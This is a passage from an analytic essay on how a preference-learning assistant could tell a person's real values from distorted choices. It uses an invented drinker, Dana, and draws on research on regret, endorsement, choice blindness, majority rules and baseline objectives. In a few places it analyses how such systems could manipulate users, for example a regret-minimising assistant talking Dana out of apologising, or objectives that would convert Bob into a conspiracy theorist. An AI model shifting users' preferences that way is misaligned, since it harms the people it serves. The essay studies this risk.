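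| Effect on true-self judgements | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Moral direction of the change, choosing between true and surface self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Moral direction of the change, rating on a scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The moral effect was smaller than in the original but still substantial. The political effect was far larger, though Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale for that study and measured political views in more detail.

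The participants judged changes of character in short descriptions, so the effect on judgements about a single drunken evening could be weaker. But if the effect carries over, people who disapprove of gambling will tend to say that the real Dana saves, and people who consider it harmless fun will say so less often. The same tendency could explain why many people would trust her medicated evenings in the version with social anxiety, since going out with friends seems good for her.

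A system trained on such judgements would put the judges' morality into Dana's reward function. If normative assumptions define the reward function, as Armstrong claims, this is a poor definition for an assistant meant to serve Dana, though not a factual error. A realist can call it a bias, but must then say what an unbiased judge would have concluded. Asking more judges would average out their individual quirks, but not a moral view that most of them share.

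## Endorsement and regret as evidence of a person's values

A designer who doesn't want to put other people's morality in Dana's reward function can ask Dana. If she wakes up and says she wishes she hadn't bet, most people will believe her. The corresponding exclusion rule is to keep a demonstration if the person endorses it, and drop or discount it if she disowns it.

The rule is incomplete until the designer specifies what Dana is judging and when. She might disown an act, such as betting £20 the night before her rent was due, and still be happy to be someone who enjoys a bet. She might disown the desire, and wish she didn't enjoy betting at all. Or she might be content with the desire until she learns that it came from months of targeted adverts, and then disown the process that produced it. She can make each judgement before, during or after the episode, so there are at least nine versions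 of the rule, and they often give different results.

### The sword and the phone

The most familiar version relies on stated regret. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tests it with the example of a person who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. The person says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone.

Let α be how much more he values the sword than the phone. Speaking is also an action, so he may have preferences about what he says. Let β be how much he prefers saying "happy" to saying "unhappy" in general, γ any extra preference for saying it when he has the sword, and δ any extra preference for saying it when he has the phone. If he is fully rational, β + γ is at least 0 and β + δ is at most 0, which gives

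$$\gamma \ge -\beta \ge \delta$$

If he is fully anti-rational and always does what he least wants, both inequalities are reversed. α appears in neither case, so his remarks alone don't show whether he wants the sword. Assuming that such remarks are accurate provides the missing constraint, that α is at least 0.

The anti-rational planner is still not ruled out. Suppose β is 0, γ is −1 and δ is 1. This man wants the sword and wants to hide this by complaining about it, but every time he tries to lie, he tells the truth instead.

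Armstrong then lets him influence which gift he gets. If he tries to get the sword and later says he wanted it, he is rational about getting things. But he could still be anti-rational about speaking, so there are now four planners to consider. Given that he wants the sword and tries to get it, two still fit, one that is rational throughout and one that is rational except when he speaks. The second takes an extra instruction to write down, so a preference for simplicity favours the first. Simplicity helps here because the regret assumption has already fixed which gift he wants, whereas it couldn't separate a reward function from its negative when the learner had only behaviour to go on.

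Repeating the experiment with other gifts strengthens the conclusion. If he keeps pursuing the things he later says he wanted, the hypothesis that his planner is rational about swords but not about bicycles or holidays needs another exception with each new gift. But repetition does little to weaken the hypothesis that he is anti-rational only about speaking, because it needs just one exception however many gifts he receives.

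Armstrong's main worry is that the meaning of the man's words depends on context. He may be speaking in private, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed him the phone, or he may really be talking about a different gift. A realistic assumption would be that stated regret is accurate except in a long list of situations, but a sensible account of the man must then include this list and is no longer simple. Unless the designer can supply the list, a learner can't easily tell a complicated exception from a complicated bias. Armstrong still thinks it useful to assume that stated regret is often correct, but warns that without other assumptions to balance this one, the system will merely minimise regret. For such a system, talking Dana out of apologising might be easier than helping her save.

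The sequel to *Normative assumptions* distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own action, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?" If Dana regrets only the bets she lost, she may just dislike losing. Regret about the bets she won would be much better evidence that she disowns betting. A commenter on the first post imagined someone who regrets every choice. If Dana also regrets her evenings of saving because she never has any fun, her regret about betting doesn't favour either reading of her.

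### Wanting to want the drug

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1971 how a person can disown a desire as well as an act. People can want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which he called a second-order volition. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but wants to act on the desire to abstain. As Rostbøll puts it, he does not want to want the drug. The willing addict is glad of his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it stopped moving him. Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who has no second-order volitions and doesn't mind which desire he acts on.

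The willing addict, the unwilling addict and the wanton might all take the same drug on the same days. A system that asks whether people endorse their desires would discount the unwilling addict's drug-taking, count the willing addict's, and get no answer about the wanton's. The willing addict is just as addicted as the unwilling one, so this version of the rule does not treat addiction itself as a distortion. Scanlon discusses a view that would support this, on which a desire is truly ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, even if we did not freely adopt it.

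Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are only desires. If someone's desires conflict, a desire about them adds to the conflict without giving any reason to let it decide. The person might also not care which of his second-order desires wins, and moving up to a third order would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had argued that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson found this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go any higher. He added that if commitment is what matters, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action, which makes the higher orders unnecessary.

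Watson instead separates desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without thinking there is anything good about doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he, when calm and not deceiving himself, would say make up a good and defensible life. This account repairs the endorsement rule by asking Dana what she thinks is worth doing instead of what she wants to want. It assumes that her judgements have an authority that her desires lack, and that they have it only when she is calm.

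The repair makes regret less reliable as evidence of a person's values. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with attitudes they no longer agree with. Someone may feel guilty about a divorce while seeing no reason to stay married. Similarly, if Dana grew up in a family that thought gambling sinful, she might feel guilty in the morning even though she thinks an occasional bet is fine. An assistant that took her guilt as evidence of her values would then be learning her parents' values.

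Watson also admits that drink or drugs can make a person's values hard to identify, because they can change what she says is worthwhile as well as what she wants. He contrasts this with hunger. People who have just eaten still think it worthwhile to eat when hungry, so nobody concludes that hunger distorts their values. We can similarly ask Dana, when she is sober, whether betting is worth doing on evenings when she has been drinking. If she says it's part of a good night out, her betting looks like eating when hungry. If she says it isn't worth doing even then, it looks more like the squash player's urge.

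### When each Dana disowns the other

This question works less well if sober Dana disowns every bet on her record and drinking Dana thinks every £20 she saved was a failure of nerve. Suppose also that Dana stands by each choice while she is making it. The table shows what a system would infer, depending on whose verdict it uses and whether it drops whole evenings or single choices.

| Verdict the system uses | What remains | Inferred utility gap |
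|---|---|---|
| Dana's at the time of each choice | 69 saves, 31 bets | 0.8 |
| Sober Dana's, dropping all drinking evenings | 63 saves, 7 bets | 2.2 |
| Drinking Dana's, dropping all sober evenings | 6 saves, 24 bets | −1.4 |
| Sober Dana's, dropping each bet | 69 saves, no bets | No finite value |
| Drinking Dana's, dropping each save | No saves, 31 bets | No finite value |
| Either's, dropping anything one of them disowns | Nothing | None |

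Dropping individual choices makes the remaining ones almost worthless as evidence. When sober, Dana disowns every bet, so removing them all makes the odds of saving infinite, and the estimate reflects only her opinion of betting. Dropping whole evenings avoids this, because her seven sober bets still count and keep the gap at 2.2. But this method assumes that everything she did in a disowned state is equally suspect, including saving on six of the evenings when she drank.

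Neither approach settles which Dana should judge the other. Watson allows that a person may have more than one standpoint, though he is inclined to think that someone with a severe enough split has none. This might be true of Dana, but an assistant holding her £20 would still not know what to do with it.

Relying on Dana's cool moments does better, because it gives the answers many people would give. It favours the sober evenings in the original story, and it could favour the medicated ones in the version with social anxiety, since anxiety is hardly a cool state. But the designer has to decide what counts as cool. Dana might be calm after two glasses of wine and agitated about money at breakfast. If the designer then says that alcohol rules out a cool moment however calm she feels, the designer is repeating the original judgement about alcohol, and her endorsement adds nothing to it.

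### Endorsing choices they never made

Asking Dana what she thinks of a choice also assumes that she is judging the choice she made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

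The effect also occurs when people compare chatbot answers, and many systems learn preferences from such comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two answers and later justify their choice, but sometimes showed them the other answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps.

People may not care much about the faces or chatbot answers they are judging. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, studied political opinions instead, during a Swedish election campaign. While 113 people filled in a survey on taxes, nuclear power and other issues, the experimenter prepared a set of answers favouring the opposite coalition, then secretly stuck it over theirs. When asked to explain the altered answers, people corrected only 22% of them, and 92% accepted a total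 score that put them in the other camp. Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group whose answers had not been changed.

Endorsing a false answer can change what people think later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues surveyed 140 people and moved some of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. People accepted about half of the changes. On a new survey a few minutes later, opinions on the altered issues had moved about 13 points further in the false direction than opinions on unaltered ones. A week later the difference was about 5 points. Among accepted answers, the shift was larger if people had also argued for them. This last comparison is weaker evidence because people chose which answers to accept.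 In the first experiment, arguing also made no significant difference across all the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

If Dana's assistant tells her that she chose to save last night and asks why that was a good idea, answering may create some of the endorsement that the question was supposed to measure. The assistant could do this by accident if its record of her choice is wrong.

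Other experiments suggest that firmly held commitments are safer. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish study for an Argentine presidential election. In person, people noticed 40% of the altered answers, and none of those who had named a candidate switched. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in a control group. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they didn't ask to change them. A system could therefore give more weight to confident endorsements. But that assumes confidence is a sign of what someone values, and drinking Dana may be very confident.

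Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are blind to the swaps at all. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When later asked to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified more than 80% of those they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. Most of those who had reported no swaps said they had thought the false outcomes were part of the experiment.

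Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that his participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. Both could be right. Grassi and colleagues' swaps were probably easier to notice, because they used no card tricks, gave people five seconds to look at each false result and swapped more than twice as many choices per person. Either way, a system that records only what people say would get false endorsements, from people who don't notice the swap or from people who notice and play along. Grassi's results suggest showing the person both options and asking directly which one she chose before asking whether she endorses it. This assumes that she remembers her choice and will contradict the assistant when it is wrong.

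### Changes people are glad of

Even if a person has an accurate record of what they chose, the episode may have changed how they judge that choice. For example, in interviews reported in *The phenomenology of psilocybin*, people described becoming less materialistic and more empathetic after taking the psychedelic drug, and one moved towards a vegan lifestyle. They often found the experience deeply meaningful.

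*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took a single dose of psilocybin (10 mg or 25 mg) or a placebo. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers rated how much their values and attitudes had changed, on a scale from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase).

| Average at twelve weeks | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
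|---|---|---|---|
| Change across all items | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

A standard personality questionnaire, which the volunteers filled in before and after, showed no difference between psilocybin and the placebo. The values questionnaire asked people how much they had changed, so it had no earlier measurement for comparison. Many of the volunteers could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and the choice-blindness experiments are a reason to be careful with people's accounts of their former attitudes. The trial is therefore better evidence that people believe psilocybin changed their values than that it did.

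Suppose, though, that the change is real. Dana takes psilocybin once, loses interest in money, and from then on gives her £20 to charity every evening, delighted with the change. If her later endorsement is enough, the assistant should learn from the donations. But by that standard it should also learn from Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, after he has become a contented conspiracy theorist. In both cases, the influence shaped the person's judgement of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

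The obvious fix is to require that the person agree to the process beforehand and endorse the result afterwards. This separates the trial volunteers, who gave informed consent, from Bob, who objects in advance. But it assumes that consent to a process covers results the person couldn't foresee. Requiring Dana to approve of the particular change in advance would avoid that assumption, but would prevent her from ever coming to value something she doesn't already appreciate.

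*Psychedelic unselfing* defends such changes differently. It argues that psychedelics can make people less preoccupied with themselves, which gives them better access to values such as concern for others and for nature. If so, Dana's later judgement deserves more weight because she now has better access to those values. The argument relies on the values being worth having. If a drug made people greedier and they were equally glad of it, few would say it had given them better access to the value of money.

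### Loyalty to a coercive group

Consent followed by endorsement may not be enough to show what a person values. In an invented case, Mira signs up for a weekend course run by a small commune. She likes it and stays. The group takes her phone, lets her sleep only four hours a night, and praises her whenever she criticises her family. A year later she gives the group all her wages. She endorses the payments, wants to want to make them, and says the training saved her life. Every version of the rule that relies on what Mira says now would count the payments as evidence of her values.

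Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a person's choices are their own, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. Alfred Mele's cases of implanted values involve psychological twins, two people who now have the same values and endorse them equally. One developed these values herself, while somebody secretly implanted them in the other. The twins would answer any question about their desires in the same way, so if only one of them has values of her own, the difference must lie in their histories.

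*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 2020) sets out a historical condition proposed by John Christman. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Mira may have watched her loyalty grow without resisting, but exhaustion and isolation could explain why she didn't resist, so her loyalty probably fails the condition.

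This seems the best repair for Mira's case. Hyun's own proposal, that authentic values have a history free of coercion and manipulation, is plausible but of little use to a designer trying to find out whether manipulation occurred. Christman's condition is easier to investigate because it refers to a psychological effect, but it still requires a list of what inhibits reflection. If that list includes little sleep and no contact with family, it might also disqualify the vows of a monk in a strict monastery. The condition also depends on what the person would have done if she had paid attention. The Mira who first signed up might resist the process if she watched all of it, but today's Mira would not.

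The condition applies to how a desire developed, so it may not exclude Dana's drunken bets. Suppose she came to enjoy betting over years of sober afternoons at the races with her father. Nothing inhibited her reflection then, so her desire to bet meets the condition. Alcohol may still explain why she acts on that desire, but the condition does not cover her actions.

### Deciding in advance

Watson expects that a person who knows a desire or a drug sways her judgement will think, when calm, that she should guard against it. Dana could do this by telling her assistant at lunchtime to refuse any bet she asks for after drinking. This is endorsement before the episode, and it has some advantages over regret. She doesn't yet know whether the bet would have won, so the outcome can't affect her verdict. She also gives up the freedom to change her mind, which is more than she would give up by apologising.

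Making a commitment is still behaviour, and a Dana who hated saving and got every decision wrong would give the same instruction. A more practical problem is that drinking Dana can make commitments too. Suppose she tells the assistant at midnight to bet £20 the next day and to ignore her if she loses her nerve. If the assistant always honours the earlier instruction, it must place the bet over sober Dana's objections.

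The designer could require Dana to confirm each commitment both when sober and when drinking. This blocks the midnight instruction, but it also lets her veto the lunchtime one while drinking, which is when it was meant to protect her savings. The requirement assumes that the two states have equal authority, which most people who make such commitments would reject. Accepting only sober commitments gives the result they want, but then the authority comes from being sober and not from deciding in advance.

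A commitment may also apply to situations that Dana didn't have in mind. At a colleague's leaving party, after two glasses of wine, she wants to put £20 into a charity sweepstake. Refusing would follow her instruction but might miss its point. The assistant could avoid this by asking for her reason at lunchtime and applying the commitment only where that reason holds. If she says she misjudges odds when she drinks, the assistant could test this by having her estimate some odds sober and again after a few glasses of wine. If her estimates don't get worse, that reason for refusing her bets doesn't hold. This approach assumes that a commitment has only as much authority as the reasons behind it. Dana may not agree, since she may have wanted a rule precisely so that nobody would reopen the question that night.

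## Temporal majority and baseline states

Dana can keep disowning her drunk self when sober and her sober self when drunk, so a designer might stop asking her and count evenings instead. She is sober on 70 of the 100 recorded evenings, so the assistant could learn only from her usual, sober state. This majority rule is attractive because it seems to work without an opinion about alcohol or answers from Dana.

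### Counting evenings

The rule has four steps:

1. Sort the demonstrations into groups by the person's state at the time.
2. Measure how much of the record each group covers.
3. Keep the largest group and drop the others.
4. Infer the reward function from the demonstrations that remain.

For Dana, the rule keeps the 70 sober evenings and infers a utility gap of 2.2 in favour of saving. If the data instead came mainly from weekends, they might contain 30 sober evenings and 70 drinking ones. Dana behaves in each state as before, so she saves on 27 of the sober evenings and 14 of the drinking ones. The rule now keeps the drinking evenings and infers a gap of −1.4, against saving, even though only the sample of evenings the assistant observed has changed.

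The switch is also abrupt. If Dana were sober on 45 of the 100 evenings, we would expect her to save on 51 or 52 of the 100, but under the rule we would count only the other 55 and conclude that she prefers betting.

A random sample of evenings would fix the weekend problem, but it wouldn't help if Dana really does drink on 70 evenings out of 100. Anyone who thinks alcohol distorts her choices is unlikely to think the distortion stops when she drinks more often.

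The first step also involves an unstated decision about how finely to divide the evenings. A designer could divide the 70 sober evenings into 25 when Dana is rested, 25 when she is tired and 20 when she is worried about money. The 30 drinking evenings would then be the largest group, and the estimate would reverse again. Requiring a group to cover more than half the record would prevent this, but with this division no group would qualify.

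The second step requires choosing a unit, and evenings are only one option. The table shows an invented month in which the assistant sees every decision Dana makes about money.

| Unit | Sober | Drinking | State the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking hours | 440 | 40 | Sober |
| Decisions | 60 | 90 | Drinking |
| Money at stake | £1,500 | £900 | Sober |
| Money at stake, without £800 rent | £700 | £900 | Drinking |

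Counting decisions gives the most weight to whatever state produces the most of them, so a betting app that offers Dana a new bet every minute could create the majority that the assistant learns from. The number of hours spent in a state is harder to inflate, but most hours contain no choice about money. Weighting decisions by their stakes seems closest to what matters, but pounds measure stakes poorly, and measuring them by how much each choice matters to Dana would require knowing the reward function that the assistant is trying to infer.

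### Majorities of choices

Economists have a more refined rule that counts choices without sorting them by state. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking of options that comes closest to everything a person chose. For each choice, they count how many of the available options the ranking places above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to swap places with it for the choice to make sense. They weight the counts by how often each choice occurs, and pick the ranking with the lowest total:

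$$I_S(f) = \min_P \sum_{(A,a)} f(A,a)\,\bigl|\{x \in A : x\,P\,a\}\bigr|$$

Here f(A, a) is the share of the record in which the person faced menu A and chose a, and x P a means that the ranking places x above a. The minimum, called the swaps index, measures how inconsistent the person is.

In Dana's original record, putting saving first requires one swap for each of the 31 bets, an average of 0.31 swaps per choice. Putting betting first requires an average of 0.69, so saving wins. In the weekend record, she saves 41 times and bets 59 times, so betting wins with an average of 0.41 swaps. With two options, the method amounts to a majority vote among her choices.

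With more than two options, the method can overrule the choices that bear most directly on a question. Suppose 45% of Dana's choices are between saving and a takeaway, and she saves. Another 45% are between a takeaway and betting, and she orders the takeaway. In 5% she can choose any of the three and orders the takeaway, and in the last 5% she can only save or bet, and she bets. The ranking saving, takeaway, betting has a penalty of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and every other ranking has a penalty of at least 0.45. The method therefore ranks saving above betting, although she bet every time those were her only options. Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* ranks betting above saving, because she never saved when she could have bet.

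Apesteguia and Ballester show that their method recovers a person's true preferences under a wide range of models in which people make random mistakes. With two options, this requires the person to choose the better one more often. If Dana's drunken bets are mistakes, the weekend record does not meet this condition.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, ignore how often a person displays a ranking. Their data are the set of rankings that the person displays in different circumstances, so each ranking counts once. They assume a "distortion function", which specifies the rankings that someone with given true preferences might display.

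Their main example is close to Dana's. A man chooses from options a, b and c, which he always sees in alphabetical order. On Mondays he behaves as if he ranks them c, a, b, and on Fridays as if he ranks them a, c, b. Perhaps he takes the first option that is good enough, or the best available one if none is, and his standards vary from day to day. If so, he passed over a on Mondays because only c met his standard, and on Fridays his standard was lower, so he took a because it came first. He must therefore prefer c to a, even if the record contains many more Fridays than Mondays.

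We can apply the same assumption to the simplified Dana, who always saves when sober and always bets when drinking. If her banking app lists "bet" before "save", she passes over betting when sober, which implies that she prefers saving. If the app lists "save" first, she passes over saving when drinking, which implies that she prefers betting. The answer no longer depends on how often she drinks, but it now depends on the order of the menu and a guess about how she reads it.

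An assumption of this kind can imply that a person's true preference between two options is the opposite of the one they show every time. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, placing b above a both times. But if anyone who misplaces two distant options also misplaces everything between them, the only true rankings that fit are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both place a above b.

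A stricter version of the majority rule is to trust only choices that stay constant across contexts and time. Ferreira reviews this proposal in *Which choices merit deference* and notes that, in an example where a person's choice of snack varies, it doesn't identify which snack is better for her. It wouldn't resolve the case of Dana's £20 either.

### When most of the record is distorted

Statisticians study how much bad data an estimate can tolerate. One extreme value can shift an average by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the good values as long as most values are good. If half the data may be bad, no method can guarantee a good estimate without further assumptions.

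For example, if Dana's record contains 50 sober evenings on which she saved and 50 drinking evenings on which she bet, either half could be the distorted one, and the record would be the same either way. The same problem arises with 70 sober evenings and 30 drinking ones if the designer allows for up to 70 distorted choices.

The majority rule avoids the problem by assuming that distortion affects less than half the record. This is a normative assumption, because a choice is distorted only if it misrepresents what Dana values. A more cautious system could keep both estimates, 2.2 and −1.4, and use a few trustworthy evenings to choose between them, but someone would still have to identify those evenings.

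### When the learner doesn't know her state

An assistant can't sort Dana's evenings if nobody recorded when she was drinking. In the terms of Siththaranjan and colleagues, her state is then hidden context, and they give a similar example of raters whose preferences depend on the day of the week when the system ignores the date. Standard preference learning then ranks options by their average rate of wins. For unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, this is a voting rule called the Borda count:

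$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

A is the set of options, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which the person prefers a to b. An option ties with itself, so p(a, a) is ½. If many people supply the comparisons, they are in effect the voters. If all the comparisons come from Dana, her states are the voters, and each state's vote is weighted by its share of the data.

Suppose the assistant learns from Dana's comparisons of three suggestions for what to do with her £20. She makes 55% of the comparisons while sober and 45% while drinking. When sober, she ranks saving first, then betting, then lending the money to her brother, who never pays it back. When drinking, she ranks betting first, then lending, then saving.

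| Suggestion | Beats saving | Beats betting | Beats lending | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | – | 55% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Bet | 45% | – | 100% | 0.65 |
| Lend | 45% | 0% | – | 0.32 |

The assistant learns to recommend betting, although Dana was sober for most of the comparisons and usually prefers saving to betting. Betting wins because she prefers it to lending in both states. Without the option to lend, saving would win by 55% to 45%. A designer who omits her state from the data therefore doesn't get majority rule by default, and the recommendation can depend on an option Dana would never choose.

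Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average utility across a person's states using comparisons alone, so the assistant may be unable to learn these averages even if one would prefer it to. For example, Dana may care intensely about saving when sober and only mildly about betting when drinking, or mildly about saving when sober and intensely about betting when drinking. Her comparisons are the same in both cases, but saving has the higher average utility in the first and betting in the second.

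The two methods agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. This might describe a tired rater, but it doesn't describe Dana, because drinking makes betting in particular more appealing. The Borda count also tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average would. This hurts a student who badly needs information about a grant, but it could help if the extreme preferences are the distorted ones.

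Siththaranjan's team also built a method that detects hidden context by learning a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data given to the model did not record which. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, 77% with only the harmlessness ratings, and 53% with both. The drop shows that something unrecorded was affecting the ratings. Applied to Dana, the method might reveal that she has two different opinions of betting, but it would not show which one to trust.

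Filtering the data by consistency has a related weakness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used to train chatbots don't reflect real preferences, and that raters who contradict themselves are one sign of this. For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. If a system doesn't know when Dana has been drinking, she looks like one of these raters, and the filter might drop her even though she is fairly predictable in each state. Ghafouri's team accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, but Dana's 69% for saving doesn't describe her in either state.

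### Choosing a baseline

Counting also works poorly when people change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and saw six of the comparisons twice in every session. The researchers measured stability against each person's "dominant response", the answer that person gave most often to a repeated comparison. On average, people departed from it about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was difficult.

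If someone changes their mind after the third of five sessions, their dominant response will reflect the view they gave up. We can't simply trust the latest answers either. Many participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been working out what they thought or just getting tired, but the choices don't show which.

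A baseline rule uses a reference point instead of counting. The assistant could learn from the person before the influence began, from the person while undrugged, or from the preferences they would have developed without the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system whose user's reward function can change. Three of these objectives correspond closely to the baselines above.

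Their "initial reward" judges everything by the reward function the person had at the start. "Privileged reward" judges everything by one reward function that the designer considers correct, such as the sober one. "Natural shifts reward" uses the reward functions that the person would have had if the system had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

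θ stands for a state of mind, and R_θ is how the person in that state rates what happens at time t. The weights are the probabilities of each state of mind under the policy of doing nothing, so the system can't raise its score by changing them.

The natural course is a better baseline than the initial state when people would have changed on their own. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns from Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Under his initial reward function, the chatbot should encourage these patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Using the natural course as the baseline takes those later doubts into account.

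The table compares these two baselines with three other objectives. Bob is the potential conspiracy theorist and Diana is the tired woman on the sofa. Derek, whose example Carroll's team adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. In the clickbait example, a user initially rates clickbait above news but becomes disillusioned after seeing clickbait.

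| Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| The person on their natural course | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Show news until the last step | Nudge her |
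| The person at the end | Convert him | Push him until the last step | Show news | Nudge her |
| Everyone the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news | Leave her alone |

Both baselines protect Bob, which is the main reason to want one. They fail Derek because they leave out how he will feel about the life the system pushes him into. Similarly, they lead the system to recommend clickbait because they leave out the views of the disillusioned user. A baseline can therefore remove the reward for changing what someone wants and still lead the system to change it as a side effect.

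The initial state also depends on when the record starts. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, the same rule requires the system to keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. Dana's baseline could be the hour before tonight's first drink or the year before she ever drank, when she was perhaps fifteen and had no money to save.

The objective in the last row of the table seems the safest. It lets the system act only if every reward function the person could have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Carroll's team acknowledge that this often leaves the system unable to do anything. Dana's two states disagree, so the assistant would have to leave her £20 alone. That isn't neutral, because it amounts to saving the money. If the app placed a bet every evening unless someone stopped it, the same objective would have the assistant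 let the bet go ahead.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They label each policy by their own intuitions, which they don't offer as ground truth, so the labels used to test the rules are open to dispute. For example, they consider it roughly acceptable to leave Diana on the sofa but find it hard to say whether nudging her is right.

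The later paper *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives up the search for an untouched baseline. It reviews evidence that people form preferences through their dealings with tools, institutions and each other, and even by answering questions about what they prefer. On this view there may be no uninfluenced Dana to return to. The paper proposes that designers regulate how a system affects the way a person's preferences develop, so that those preferences stay coherent, well informed, endorsed by the person on reflection and protected from manipulation. This seems a better description of what people want from an assistant, but it makes "not manipulated" a requirement without providing a test for it.

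*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system that keeps updating its picture of a user still assumes stability if it treats the latest picture as its target. Tan and colleagues want an assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant instead of matching its user's preferences. Under those standards, it might well have to refuse to help someone bet while drunk. In that case, people already made the judgement about alcohol when they agreed on the standards.

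### Opioids, antidepressants and a Parkinson's drug

Dana sobers up by morning, so the drink is easy to treat as a brief interruption. Either kind of rule is harder to apply to three hypothetical patients whose drugs have well-known effects.

Ruth has taken opioids for back pain for ten years and is now dependent on them. Tom was depressed for twelve years, and for the past two he has taken an antidepressant that works. Alan has Parkinson's disease. Three years into his record, he began taking a dopamine agonist, which mimics dopamine, a chemical messenger that the disease depletes. These drugs make a minority of patients gamble compulsively, and Alan, who had never cared for gambling, has now gambled for six years.

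| Patient | Majority of the record | Before the drug | Off the drug now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | On opioids | In pain, but not dependent | In withdrawal |
| Tom | Depressed | Depressed | Well, or depressed again |
| Alan | Gambling | Not gambling | Probably not gambling, but with worse symptoms |

Under the majority rule, we would learn from Ruth's behaviour on opioids, Tom's while depressed and Alan's while gambling. Few people would accept the last two. During Alan's first three years on the drug, the rule would have given the opposite answer, and that answer changed only because nobody intervened. The rule gives more weight to behaviour under a harmful influence the longer that influence lasts.

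Looking only at undrugged choices fails Ruth most clearly. Someone dependent on opioids who stops suddenly may sweat, vomit and be unable to sleep, and often craves the drug intensely. An assistant that learned from those days would conclude that Ruth wants opioids more than anything. (A rational addict might also keep taking a drug to avoid withdrawal, as in Becker and Murphy's model.) Ignoring every choice she made on opioids would also discard ten years in which she raised children and changed jobs.

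Her state before the drug is a better guide to whether she wanted to become dependent, but a poor guide to what she should do now, because she can't return to it by stopping. The natural course is no easier to use as a baseline, since it requires guessing what ten years of back pain would have been like without the prescription.

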